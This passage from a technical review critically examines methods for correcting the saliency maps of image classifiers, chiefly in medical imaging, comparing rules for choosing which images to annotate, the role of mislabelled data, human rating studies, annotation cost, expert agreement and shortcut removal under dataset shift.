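Correcting only errors would have missed 176 of the 232 unreasonable maps, or about three-quarters. It would also have sent the annotator 63 photographs whose maps were already reasonable, more than half of the errors. For a photograph like the one with the beard, Gao and colleagues suggest that the network may have seen too few similar examples in training. Adding photographs of that kind would probably help more than redrawing the map.

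Still, the network was wrong more often on photographs with unreasonable maps (24%) than on those with reasonable ones (12%). But the link may be weaker in medicine. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found that a map's plausibility barely distinguished correct findings from incorrect ones on chest X-rays.

Choosing images by their maps takes a lot of work because someone has to judge every map. *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (2024) reduces the work by asking for yes-or-no judgments instead of drawings. Two online workers look at the map for each training image and say whether the highlighted area is relevant. If they disagree, the researchers don't use that image to guide the network's attention. The workers judge maps for images the network got right as well as those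 it got wrong, but a "no" doesn't show where the network should have looked.

### When the label is wrong

An image can also count as misclassified because its label is wrong. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (Zhang, Shou and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 10% of manually labelled medical images may have the wrong label. Tired or inexperienced doctors overlook tiny lesions. Some diseases have no clear boundary between them, so specialists disagree about where to draw it. Some standards are also partly subjective, such as whether a photograph is clear enough to grade.

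If an expert corrects only the images a network appears to get wrong, mislabelled images will make up a larger share of them than of the whole dataset. If 60 of 1,000 retinal photographs have the wrong label and a network identifies the true condition in 90% of the photographs, its prediction will differ from the label on 94 of the 940 correctly labelled photographs and 54 of the 60 mislabelled ones. More than a third of its apparent errors are therefore labelling mistakes. With a network that is right about 96% of the photographs, the share rises to about 60%. As the network's accuracy improves, the expert spends a larger share of their time on images it classified correctly.

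Zhang and colleagues use the same effect to find bad labels. They took 10,788 retinal photographs that senior ophthalmologists had checked repeatedly and reversed the labels of 648 (6%). They then trained a network for eight passes and recorded its loss on each photograph after every pass. The loss usually falls steadily when the label is right, but tends to stay high or fluctuate when it is wrong. An algorithm sorted the photographs into two groups by the pattern of their losses and flagged 980 as suspicious, of which 488 had reversed labels.

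About half of the photographs on which the network persistently did poorly had the wrong label, compared with 6% of the whole set. Real labeling mistakes fall mainly on ambiguous images, so they may be harder to detect than these artificial ones. The method already tended to miss reversed labels on diseased eyes with very small lesions and on healthy eyes photographed through a stained lens.

An ophthalmologist asked to mark the disease in a healthy eye will find nothing to mark. The request is still useful if it leads to a corrected label, though the benefit may be small. After Zhang and colleagues restored the right labels to the flagged photographs, accuracy on 1,400 test photographs rose from 95.93% to 96.50%, or about eight more photographs classified correctly.

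A wrong label is more dangerous when the editor trusts it. Mitsuhara and colleagues' tool lets an editor adjust the highlighted area until the labelled class appears. If the label is wrong, the edited map will help train the network to repeat the mistake.

### GRADIA's comparison of errors and bad maps

Gao and colleagues compared the selection rules directly in Study 1. They collected 5,000 photographs, half of men and half of women, and trained a ResNet-50 on 3,500 of them. The 750 photographs in the table above were the validation set. The annotator drew a mask for each of the 295 of these that had a wrong prediction, an unreasonable map or both.

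They then fine-tuned four copies of the network. They trained one on labels alone and the other three on labels plus GRADIA's map loss, using masks from a different group of images for each. The table shows the results on the remaining 750 photographs. Three people judged whether each map was reasonable, and the majority decided.

| Source of the masks | Number of masks | Accuracy | Reasonable maps | Errors with a reasonable map | Errors with an unreasonable map |
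|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.13% | 45.2% | 33 | 101 |
| Errors | 119 | 82.53% | 72.4% | 87 | 44 |
| Unreasonable maps | 232 | 81.86% | 79.5% | 99 | 37 |
| Both | 295 | 82.93% | 81.6% | 94 | 34 |

Choosing different images to correct made no significant difference to accuracy. The best copy of the network classified eight more of the 750 photographs correctly than the worst, a difference that chance could easily produce.

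Every group of masks improved the maps, and the largest group improved them most. Gao and colleagues conclude that it helps to look for unreasonable maps as well as errors. But the copy trained on unreasonable maps had nearly twice as many masks as the one trained on errors, so the extra masks alone could explain its better maps. Its maps overlapped the regions marked by an annotator only slightly more (average IoU 0.34 against 0.32), and the difference was not significant. A fair test would use 119 masks from each group, plus 119 from photographs chosen at random.

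The first 119 masks produced three-quarters of the total improvement in the share of reasonable maps, even though 63 of them came from photographs whose maps were already reasonable. They also reduced the number of accurate predictions with unreasonable maps from 310 to 163, although none of them came from photographs of that kind. The network apparently learned to keep the highlight on the person, a general rule it could have learned from almost any set of masked photographs. The choice of images might matter more in medicine, where the right region differs from one disease to another.

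With all 295 masks, errors with unreasonable maps fell by 67, but errors with reasonable maps rose by 61, so the total fell only from 134 to 128. Most of the remaining errors just had better-looking maps. If bad maps had been causing the errors, correcting the maps should have removed many of them.

The additional errors with reasonable maps may have occurred because the map loss changed the maps much more than it changed the predictions. Gao and colleagues' explanation is more complicated. They noticed that training shrank the highlighted areas, sometimes until nothing recognisable was left, and they suspect that this produced the additional errors. But a map that shows nothing recognisable fails their first question and should count as unreasonable.

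The training also made a reasonable map somewhat less useful as a sign that the prediction was right. The network was right on 90% of the photographs with reasonable maps when trained without masks, and on 85% when trained with all 295 masks. On photographs with unreasonable maps, it was right 75% of the time in both cases.

Whether a map counts as reasonable also depends on the judge. The single annotator accepted 69% of the original network's maps on the validation photographs, while the three judges accepted 45% of the maps from the copy fine-tuned on labels alone. Fine-tuning may have made the maps worse, but the judges may also have been stricter. They saw the maps from all four copies for each photograph, which could have made the uncorrected ones look worse.

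### Blacking out parts of the most confident errors

In *IMIL*, Rao, Fisher and colleagues (2024) corrected the image instead of the map. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect tuberculosis using 530 chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and kept 132 more for testing. After 70 of 100 passes through the training images, they paused and picked the 20 errors on which the network was most confident.

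A radiology resident saw each of these X-rays with its heat map, the network's prediction and the correct label. The resident then selected the relevant squares on a 4-by-4 grid, and the software blacked out the rest. The altered X-rays replaced the originals for the last 30 passes. The method used no map loss because the network can't use tissue that is no longer in the image. Three residents did this for three separate networks, and each resident needed less than half an hour.

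| Training method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.4% | 0.832 |
| Resident 1 | 84.6% | 0.857 |
| Resident 2 | 83.5% | 0.853 |
| Resident 3 | 82.4% | 0.858 |
| CutOut | 79.7% | 0.817 |
| MixUp | 83.4% | 0.878 |

All three networks did better than the one trained in the ordinary way, but only by about three to six X-rays out of 132. MixUp, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, achieved similar accuracy and a higher AUC without a clinician's input.

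Rao and colleagues expected correcting the network's most confident errors to help more than correcting randomly chosen images, but they didn't test this. They compared the residents' work with CutOut, which blacks out a small patch at a random position. CutOut differs from their method in which images it alters, when it alters them and how much it removes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the choice of images or of the residents' knowledge. Isolating these effects would take two more networks, one for which residents blacked out parts of 20 random X-rays and one for which a program blacked out random squares in the original 20 misclassified X-rays.

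The most confident errors are also the ones most likely to have wrong labels. A resident who sees a healthy chest labelled as tuberculosis still has to select some region, and the network then trains on that region with the wrong label. Healthy X-rays are a problem even when labelled correctly, because the residents were told to prioritise a single region, but a chest is normal only if there is no disease anywhere in it. And if most of the 20 X-rays had the same label, the network could learn to predict that label from the black squares.

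### Training errors and validation errors

A network that fits its training images well misclassifies few of them. Mitsuhara and colleagues had plenty of misclassified images on ImageNet because they used the 100 classes on which their network did worst. But they trained each of their retinal networks for 9,500 passes through about 160 photographs, long enough for most networks to memorise nearly all the labels. They used existing lesion outlines, so they didn't need misclassified images there. A hospital with a similarly small dataset that planned to have maps redrawn only for misclassified images might find almost none.

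The few training errors that remain are also a poor sample of the network's weaknesses. Many will be on images that are unusually hard or have wrong labels, which is why Zhang and colleagues' method works. The errors that matter to a hospital are the ones on new patients, including those caused by a shortcut that fitted the training images.

Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting corrections on validation photographs, which the network had not yet trained on. But once the network trains on those photographs, they can no longer serve as validation data. The researchers then need another set of labelled images, or they risk choosing settings that suit only the corrected photographs.

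Setting aside a separate set of images for corrections solves this but leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when data are scarce. If Rao and colleagues had set aside 15% of their 662 X-rays, they would have lost about 100 training images, and a network with 80% accuracy would have made about 20 errors to correct.

Cross-validation would use the data more efficiently, because researchers could check for errors on every training image. They could divide the images into five parts, train five networks on four parts each, and collect each network's errors on the remaining part. But the maps would come from five different networks, so some corrections might address faults that the final network doesn't have.

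Neither solution helps with a shortcut that works throughout the hospital's data, because it will produce few errors in any part of them.

### Choosing by confidence or by the map

For the bird images, Mitsuhara and colleagues started with the photographs on which the network was least confident. This rule still supplies images after the network stops making errors, and it includes predictions that were correct by a narrow margin. But it puts confident predictions based on a shortcut last. The team didn't compare this order with any other, so the bird results can't show whether it helped.

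In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared such rules on text, with equal numbers of annotations. They trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added a penalty when the words that influenced the model differed from those that people had marked. They applied this penalty to 5%, 15% or 50% of the training reviews, chosen in five different ways. The table shows the average accuracy on three collections of reviews that the model had not trained on: Amazon products, Yelp restaurants and longer film reviews.

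| Reviews chosen for annotation | 5% | 15% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.4 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Lowest confidence in the correct label | 92.5 | 88.2 | 77.7 |
| Highest confidence in the correct label | 92.0 | 91.7 | 92.5 |
| Lowest importance scores | 94.4 | 93.5 | 92.3 |
| Highest importance scores | 91.4 | 92.4 | 91.3 |

Without any annotations the average was 90.9, and with all of them it was 94.0. Choosing the images with the lowest confidence in the correct label puts misclassified images first, so this is the closest test of the rule Mitsuhara and colleagues used. It was no better than random selection at 5% and worse at 15% and 50%. The very low figure at 50% may be unreliable, because the three training runs varied so widely that one could have failed.

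The best rule at 5% and 15% was to choose reviews in which even the most influential words had low importance scores. The equivalent for images might be to choose those whose maps have no clear peak. But no rule was consistently better than random selection on tests that used artificial sentences to check specific language skills.

*Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention* compares random selection with three other rules for choosing images. The first picks the images the network is least certain about, and the second picks a varied set. The third, the system's own, fits a statistical model to the network's maps and picks the images whose maps are most typical. If a "boat" classifier usually highlights water, the user will mostly see maps that highlight water, so the corrections will address a common fault.

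After fine-tuning on 2,560 annotated images, accuracy on photographs of boats and aeroplanes was 86.3% with random selection, 86.8% with the least certain images, 87.1% with a varied set and 87.4% with images that had typical maps. The order was the same on photographs of faces, but all four results were within half a percentage point of each other. Images with typical maps were also faster to annotate, probably because the same faults kept recurring. In a trial with 16 students, annotating them with clicks took an average of 5.3 seconds per image, compared with 6.7 seconds for random images.

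Uddin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select Like Humans*, combine uncertainty with a direct check of the map. They score each medical image by

$$\text{score}=\lambda H+(1-\lambda)D,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the network is undecided, and $D$ is one minus the Dice overlap between the Grad-CAM map and the expert region. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A confident prediction with a misplaced map can therefore still get a high score.

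The experiments started with 150 random images and added 60 in each of seven rounds, for a total of 570. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was higher than with random selection: 77.2% against 58.0% on brain scans, 52.4% against 45.5% on one set of chest X-rays, and 52.7% against 38.3% on another. These differences are far larger than those in the other comparisons.

However, the rule needs an expert region for every image before it can choose any. It saves the cost of labels, which are usually cheaper than regions, so a hospital that has to pay experts to draw the regions would save very little. The score also favours small lesions. If a lesion fills one cell of the grid and the map highlights that cell and its eight neighbours, the Dice overlap is only $2/(9+1)=0.2$, even though the map is centred on the lesion.

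Uddin and colleagues tested values of $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.9, so they never tested uncertainty or the map alone. They still conclude that neither is enough alone, because the extreme values in this range gave worse results. Their experiment can't show how much of the gain came from checking the maps and how much came from choosing uncertain images, which needs no expert regions.

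## Studies with human editors, raters and learners

Most papers evaluate a corrected map by its overlap with the region an expert marked, because a program can calculate this score for thousands of images. In the second study of their GRADIA paper, Gao and colleagues also had people rate the maps. For one network, the overlap rose but the raters' opinion of the maps fell.

### A higher overlap score and a worse map

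Gao and colleagues used the same photographs of men and women as in their comparison of which images to correct, but this time they trained an ABN as well as the plain ResNet-50. Using the same criteria as before, the annotator drew masks for 433 of the 750 validation photographs for the ABN, compared with 295 for the ResNet-50. Gao and colleagues then trained one copy of the ABN further on labels alone and another on labels and the 433 masks. They compared these two networks and the ResNet-50 from the first study that had trained with GRADIA on all 295 masks.

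Three people judged whether the maps for the 750 test photographs showed enough of the person and nothing unnecessary. Their agreement was at least 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another five people rated the maps' quality from 1 to 5.

| Network | IoU | Reasonable maps | Quality rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABN, labels only | 0.19 | 22.9% | 2.96 | 81.2% |
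| ABN, 433 masks | 0.29 | 5.9% | 2.81 | 82.4% |
| GRADIA, 295 masks | 0.36 | 81.6% | 3.89 | 82.9% |

Training on the masks raised the ABN's IoU by half, but the judges accepted only 44 of its maps, down from 172. Acceptance fell because they saw irrelevant objects in 706 maps, up from 576. They found enough detail to classify the person in 739, up from 725. The ABN's attention had spread to cover more of both the person and the surroundings.

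IoU can reward this kind of spreading. Suppose a person fills 20 cells of a 14-by-14 grid. A highlight on four cells of the face has an IoU of $4/20=0.2$, and a judge would probably accept it. A highlight on the whole person and 49 cells of background has a higher IoU, $20/69\approx0.29$, but a judge would reject it.

Gao and colleagues describe the spreading but don't explain it. One possible cause is the form $g\cdot(1+M)$, if their ABN used it. Background features would then reach the classifier even where $M$ is zero, so highlighting them may do little harm to the prediction.

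The fall from 22.9% to 5.9% also makes the change look larger than it was, because the judges had to reject a map if they could recognise a single irrelevant object, however well it covered the person. On the five-point scale, the ABN's maps became only slightly worse. Only 112 of GRADIA's maps showed irrelevant objects, but 80 showed too little of the person to classify, compared with 11 for the ABN trained on masks.

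The judgements were at least repeatable. The judges in both studies accepted 612 of the GRADIA network's 750 maps. Seven people in the first study gave an average quality rating of 3.97, and five in the second gave 3.89. But recognising a person in a photograph takes no expertise, so these results are weak evidence of how consistently doctors would judge medical maps.

In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists looked at five saliency maps for a muscle disease. They repeatedly objected to highlights that extended beyond the relevant anatomy, and some distrusted the highlighted regions altogether.

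### Developers and a planted shortcut

*Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* tested its editing tool, DeepFuse, with 12 developers. The researchers had planted a shortcut by adding a green star to a third of the photographs of men in the training set. In the validation and test sets, they put the star on every photograph of a woman and on none of the photographs of men. A network trained on the altered training set classified 47.6% of the test photographs correctly.

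Each developer reviewed the maps for the 500 validation photographs and corrected those that highlighted something other than the person. The network then trained further with a map loss. The 12 resulting networks averaged 82.95% accuracy and an IoU of 0.39, compared with 79.0% and 0.26 for one network trained further without the developers' maps. All 12 did better than that network, so the gain didn't depend on one skilful editor.

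The accuracy figures can't show that the networks learned to ignore the star. Further training without the maps raised accuracy by 31 points, which would be hard to explain unless that training used the labels of the validation photographs. Every validation photograph with a star shows a woman, as in the test set, so a network that learned this reversed shortcut would have done very well on the test.

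Six of the 12 developers said that adjusting a map could be subjective, and the researchers concluded that users need firmer guidelines, especially for medical images. Before designing the tool, the researchers had interviewed five professional developers about saliency maps. One said he would care less about better maps if accuracy did not improve, and another said "accuracy is still the king".

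### Doctors redrawing maps for several findings

*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that few researchers have asked clinicians what they think of model explanations. Even fewer have let clinicians correct them. *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets doctors do this without programming, for images that can show several findings at once.

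The doctor first sees how common each finding is and which ones tend to occur together. After choosing a finding, the doctor sees its Grad-CAM map on each validation image, with a tick or a cross showing whether the network's answer was right. The doctor can save a good map as a training target with one click. For a bad map, the doctor draws a polygon around the correct area, and can draw a separate one for each finding in the image. The network then trains further on the labels and on the squared difference between its maps and the polygons. When training finishes, the tool shows the new maps beside the old ones, and the doctor can start another round.

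The tool can sort the images in three ways, so that doctors see the likeliest problems first:

- by how far the network's prediction is from a confident, correct answer
- by how concentrated or diffuse the map is
- by how strongly the finding depends on others that often accompany it.

As Shi and colleagues write it, the formula for the last of these sorting methods uses only counts from the whole dataset, so it gives every image the same score for a given finding and can't rank them. Three of the six doctors in the user study chose this method. One doctor said that the recommended images didn't always match clinical priorities, and wanted the tool to suggest medically similar cases.

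Shi and colleagues measured accuracy in a separate experiment on about a tenth of ChestX-ray14. Physicians picked 100 X-rays, with a focus on pleural thickening, and outlined the relevant regions. Pleural thickening is a rare finding in the lining of the lungs that the network often got wrong. The researchers trained one copy of the network further on these images with labels alone, and another with labels and outlines.

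| Result for pleural thickening | Before | Labels only | Labels and outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.675 |
| Share of cases detected | 30.6% | 32.0% | 37.5% |
| Share of reported cases that were correct | 12.9% | 14.0% | 16.0% |

The comparison is fair because both copies trained on the same images. But the test set had only about 1,100 X-rays, and about 3% of the full collection shows pleural thickening, so there were probably 30 to 40 cases. The rise in detection from 32.0% to 37.5% would then mean about two more patients detected. With so few cases, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.05, nearly as large as the gain in AUC. Even after the correction, five out of six cases the model reported were false alarms. Shi and colleagues give no results for the other 13 findings, and the extra attention to pleural thickening could have made those results worse.

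The researchers also compared ways of choosing which X-rays to outline. The AUC for pleural thickening was 0.631 with 100 X-rays chosen at random and 0.620 with 50 chosen for that finding. Outlining a rare finding plausibly helps most with that finding, since a random set contains few examples of it.

In the user study, six ear, nose and throat doctors each worked with an engineer to improve the network's recognition of foreign bodies in the ear canal, using photographs taken inside the ear. Three of the doctors had never worked with engineers or AI. Each doctor redrew between 18 and 49 regions over three to five rounds of training. In one doctor's examples, the map shifted until it covered a black object in one ear and a strand of hair in another.

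Doctors rated the tool higher than engineers did. For help with rare findings, doctors gave it an average of 5.67 out of 7 and engineers gave it 4.83. For help with telling apart findings that occur together, the averages were 5.17 and 4.5. Several doctors said the maps had moved to the right places, while two engineers said the accuracy measures had changed only slightly. Shi and colleagues don't report those measures, so the doctors' ratings are mainly evidence that the maps looked better. The participants also had no other tool for comparison, only their memory of how they normally work.

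### Novices with a network as their teacher

Hattori and colleagues used a corrected network to teach people. They recruited 36 people, mostly in their twenties, who knew nothing about retinal disease. Everyone took a test of 60 retinal photographs, half of them showing disease, then studied for 30 minutes and took the test again. The researchers divided them into three groups of 12 with similar starting scores.

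One group studied photographs with the correct labels. The other two used an application built around an ABN. When a learner misjudged a photograph, the application had the learner edit an attention map and showed how each edit changed the network's output. This continued until the network gave the right answer with a high score, and the learner then saw the network's own map for comparison. The network had trained on labels alone for one of these two groups and on both labels and corrected maps for the other.

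| Study method | Score before | Score after | Spread after (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | 55.7% | 77.8% | 3.7 |
| Application with uncorrected network | 57.5% | 69.9% | 9.2 |
| Application with corrected network | 53.5% | 79.4% | 2.5 |

The group that learned from the corrected network finished 1.7 points ahead of the group that studied labelled photographs, a difference of one photograph out of 60. Given the spread within the groups, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, so chance could easily explain it. The results therefore hardly support Hattori and colleagues' conclusion that learning from the corrected network works better than ordinary study.

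The clear difference is that learners with the corrected network scored 9.6 points higher than those with the uncorrected one, with a standard error of about 2.8. Learners with the uncorrected network also did worse than those with no network, and two of the 12 who used it scored lower on the second test than on the first.

The two networks were almost equally accurate. The uncorrected one classified 94.44% of its test photographs correctly and the corrected one 97.22%. Hattori and colleagues don't give the size of the test set, but these percentages equal 34/36 and 35/36, so if it had 36 photographs, the corrected network classified one more correctly.

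The maps are therefore a more likely reason for the difference in teaching. One learner with the uncorrected network complained that highlighting suspected disease was unrelated to the network's evaluation. Another found it hard to correct mistaken ideas because the network focused on different areas. Correcting the maps may have made the output respond more sensibly when a person highlighted a lesion, and a test of accuracy on unedited photographs would not measure this. But there was only one network of each kind, so another difference between the two training runs could have caused the effect.

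The evidence that learners found out where to look is much weaker. Hattori and colleagues compared learners' own maps with the diseased regions for only four people per group. In the corrected network's group, the average IoU rose from 0.111 to 0.131, but one person's large improvement accounts for the entire rise, and individual scores fell for two of the four people.

### The cost of drawing and checking maps

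In the MEDebiaser study, each doctor took an average of between 20.6 and 23.3 seconds to redraw a region once the image was on the screen. One doctor finished in 388 seconds and another in 1,127. Shi and colleagues attribute this difference to the first doctor drawing rough outlines and the second drawing precise ones, but the second also drew 49 regions, compared with the first's 18, and took only 1.4 seconds longer per region.

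At 22 seconds each, 1,000 regions would take about six hours, not counting the time spent finding images that need correction or waiting for the network to train between rounds. Even in this short study, one doctor was unwilling to spend much time on annotation, and another said that a large dataset would be exhausting.

Simpler marks save some time but lose precision. Shi and colleagues timed several ways of marking a region before choosing polygons for their tool. A box took 12.4 seconds on average and had an accuracy score of 0.78, while a polygon took 19.7 seconds and scored 0.92. Painting the region with a brush was slightly slower and less accurate than drawing a polygon.

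Software can do most of the drawing when it already recognises the object. DeepFuse's users needed an average of 25 minutes for 500 photographs, or three seconds each. They were this fast because another network had already outlined the people, and users mainly confirmed or rejected its suggestions. Few hospitals will have such a network for a rare disease. Detailed anatomy takes far longer to correct, even when software draws the first version. For *Hepatic Vessel Map (HVM)*, a collection of liver scans, a junior radiologist spent an average of 1.5 hours per case correcting the software's outlines, and a senior radiologist spent another half hour checking them.

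Checking maps is also time-consuming. In GRADIA's first study, each rater had to judge four maps for each of 750 photographs. Gao and colleagues estimated that this would take more than eight hours without breaks, at ten seconds per map, but the fastest raters took three days and the slowest a week. A team that wants human judgements of its maps, not just an overlap score, has to repeat this work for every new version of the network.

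### How far experts agree on the region

A map loss treats one expert's region as correct, but another expert might have drawn a different one. If two radiologists' outlines have an IoU of 0.5, a network that reproduces one outline perfectly will score only 0.5 against the other.

Experts agree closely on structures with clear edges. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, radiologists' boxes around the heart and lungs had an average IoU of about 0.92. For the liver scans, two radiologists' outlines of blood vessels and tumours had a Dice overlap of 0.89 to 0.94. This overlap may overstate their independent agreement, because the annotation began with outlines from software.

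Disease is often less clear-cut. *Radiomics-Guided Global-Local Transformer for Weakly Supervised Pathology Localization in Chest X-Rays* (2022) reports very high agreement between two radiologists, but they marked only ten X-rays, with 90 seconds to draw a box on each. The REFLACX radiologists also marked abnormalities, and had to discuss some X-rays where their marks overlapped poorly.

Experts often disagree even about the diagnosis of retinal disease. In *Development and Application of a Standardized Testset*, 47 ophthalmologists took an exam in classifying retinal photographs, and 15 passed. Agreement among those 15 was 0.75 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two people. They then classified 6,327 photographs in groups of three. All three agreed on 58% of the photographs, and each gave a different answer on 277. Doctors who disagree about whether an eye is diseased,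 or how badly, are unlikely to draw the same corrected map for it.

Annotators also disagree about individual lesions. Their labels varied so much during the creation of MAPLES-DR, a set of 198 retinal photographs with lesions outlined pixel by pixel, that a separate paper, *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, examines the variation.

When several experts mark the same images, researchers must decide how to combine their marks. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* scored the network's heat maps on 65 retinal photographs against everything that any of three ophthalmologists had marked, and also against only what all three had marked. The same choice arises in training, where a target made from the common marks would penalise a network for highlighting a real lesion that one expert missed, while a target made from all the marks would include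 anything that any expert marked by mistake.

Gaze is the least consistent guide. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) found a correlation of 0.632 between different radiologists' gaze maps for the same chest X-ray. Radiologists spend much of their time looking at the middle of any chest X-ray, so their gaze maps would be similar even if they were looking at different patients. Correcting for this reduced the correlation to 0.028. On a scale like the AUC, agreement fell from 0.790 to 0.558, barely above chance.

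A network trained to match one radiologist's gaze would therefore learn mostly where radiologists look on every chest X-ray, and very little about the individual patient that a second radiologist would confirm. This fits Knights's result with shuffled attention maps.

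## Performance at other hospitals and under changed conditions

If correcting a network's maps removes a shortcut, it should help most on images from another source, such as a hospital that supplied no training data, because the shortcut no longer works there. Networks also most need improvement on such images, as Zech and colleagues' results for Indiana showed. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) describes a tuberculosis classifier that was nearly perfect on held-out images from its training source but much less accurate on two outside collections.

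Other hospitals are a hard test for map correction because shortcuts are only one reason a network performs worse there. Hospitals also differ in their scanners, their patients and how their doctors label images. Correcting a network's map so that it no longer highlights a hospital's marker won't help if its training images showed no lungs as dark as those in another hospital's X-rays.

### Planting a shortcut and then reversing it

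Viviano and colleagues planted shortcuts in three tasks and reversed them in the test images. In the simplest task, the network has to tell whether an artificial image contains one cross or two. Each image also has a small square in a bottom corner. In the 500 training images, the square was on the left if there was one cross and on the right if there were two. In the test images, the sides were swapped, so a network that relied only on the square would get every answer wrong and have an AUC of 0.

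The other two tasks use real chest X-rays. For the task of detecting an enlarged heart, the networks were trained on 5,542 images from two collections, PadChest from Spain and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the training set, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest and 90% of those without one came from the NIH; in the test set, these proportions were reversed. For the task of detecting pneumonia, the networks were trained on 2,696 images from a single collection, with a similar 90/10 link between the disease and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Viviano and colleagues also made versions of both tasks without these links.

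Radiologists had drawn boxes around the pneumonia, but nobody drew regions for the heart task. Viviano and colleagues instead used the same circle for every image in that task, because the two hospitals' X-rays differed most around the edges. The heart experiment therefore tests a rough rule about where to look, not expert judgement about individual patients.

Their own method, ActDiff (short for activation difference), uses the expert region without computing a map. It makes a second copy of each training image, in which the pixels outside the region are randomly shuffled, and minimises

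$$L=L_{cls}+\lambda\,\lVert o(x_{masked})-o(x)\rVert_2 .$$

Here $x$ is the full image, $x_{masked}$ is the copy, and $o$ is the list of features the last layer uses to calculate the class. If the network relies on a marker in the corner, shuffling the corner changes the features and the penalty rises. If it relies only on the region, the two lists are the same and the penalty is zero.

An adversarial version trains a second network to distinguish the full image's features from the shuffled copy's, and trains the classifier to produce features that the second network can't distinguish. Viviano and colleagues compared both methods with GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons, which penalise sensitivity to pixels outside the region. They also tried masked training, in which the network trains only on the shuffled copies and then classifies full images.

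On the crosses, the ordinary network quickly learned the shortcut and scored an AUC of about 0. Networks trained with masking, ActDiff or the adversarial version learned to count the crosses. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons kept the network from relying on the square, but training was unstable and the network never reached full accuracy. Networks whose saliency maps overlapped the crosses more tended to have a higher AUC, as advocates of map correction would expect.

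The X-ray results were less clear. The table shows averages over ten training runs. Overlap is the intersection over union between the expert region and a map of input gradients.

| Training method | Heart, link: AUC | Heart, link: overlap | Heart, no link: AUC | Pneumonia, link: AUC | Pneumonia, link: overlap | Pneumonia, no link: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
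| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

Using the regions helped only when there was a shortcut to remove. Without a planted link, no method raised the AUC by more than 0.01 over ordinary training, and ActDiff lowered it by 0.30 on the heart task and 0.16 on pneumonia. A developer who doesn't know whether the data contain a shortcut could easily make the network worse by using the regions.

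Even when the regions helped, they didn't fully offset the effect of the planted link. The link lowered the ordinary network's score on the heart task by 0.23, and the best method, masked training, recovered 0.07 of that. The maps from masked training overlapped the circle slightly less than the ordinary network's did.

The maps were an even poorer guide to performance on the pneumonia task. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap fell. It also fell when Viviano and colleagues measured saliency by covering parts of the image and recording how much the output changed, so the drop wasn't limited to gradient-based maps. GradMask produced the best maps, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. Across all the runs on real X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no reliable relationship between overlap and AUC, and came to doubt that saliency maps can show whether a network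 has learned a shortcut.

They suggest that a network can learn filters from inside the region and still respond to similar patterns outside it. A shortcut may also lie inside the region, where none of these methods would remove it. They caution that their datasets were small and the shifts extreme. The link between disease and X-ray view reversed from 90/10 to 10/90, a change few hospitals will ever see.

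### How much of the gain came from the regions

The gains also depended on how Viviano and colleagues tuned the networks. They set the weight of each penalty and chose when to stop training using validation images that had the reversed link, like the test images. A hospital would need labelled images from a different source to do the same. A hospital that had such images could also add them to the training set, which might weaken the shortcut without any expert regions.

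When the validation images had the same link as the training images, ActDiff scored 0.33 on the pneumonia task, below the ordinary network's 0.37. The penalty weight was 1 instead of 1.6, but this change is too small to explain such a large fall, so the gain must have depended mainly on using the reversed images to decide when to stop training.

Another result raises doubts about whether ActDiff's penalty had any effect. In a wider search for the best settings, Viviano and colleagues arrived at a penalty weight of about one trillionth for the pneumonia task, and the network scored 0.71, slightly higher than with the full penalty. They suspect that even a tiny weight makes the penalty powerful on this task, but that is hard to believe because a penalty that small would probably change the parameters by less than the computer's rounding error.

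A more likely cause is the learning rate, which was nearly 600 times lower for this network than for the ordinary one and could have slowed its learning of the shortcut. The shuffled copies could also have had an effect just by passing through the network, because it rescales its features using averages over all the images it processes. These possible explanations make the large gain from 0.20 to 0.68 weak evidence that penalising differences outside an expert region works.

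The results for Right for the Right Reasons have a similar problem. On both tasks with a planted link, the search selected the smallest weight in its range, 0.0001, so the penalty was barely active. Yet on the heart task the method's AUC was 0.13 below that of ordinary training, which used a learning rate about 12 times higher. These results are therefore a poor test of the method, and they suggest that the learning rate alone can change the AUC by as much as most of the differences in the table.

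GradMask had almost the same learning rate as ordinary training on both tasks with a link, so its results are easier to trust. It raised the AUC on the heart task by 0.04, and by 0.10 (from 0.64 to 0.74, over five runs) when the validation images had the same link as the training images rather than the reversed link. GradMask's maps also improved on this task, but its gain on pneumonia disappeared without the reversed validation images. The best evidence from these experiments is therefore that discouraging a network from using the edges of an X-ray can help when the edges reveal the hospital.

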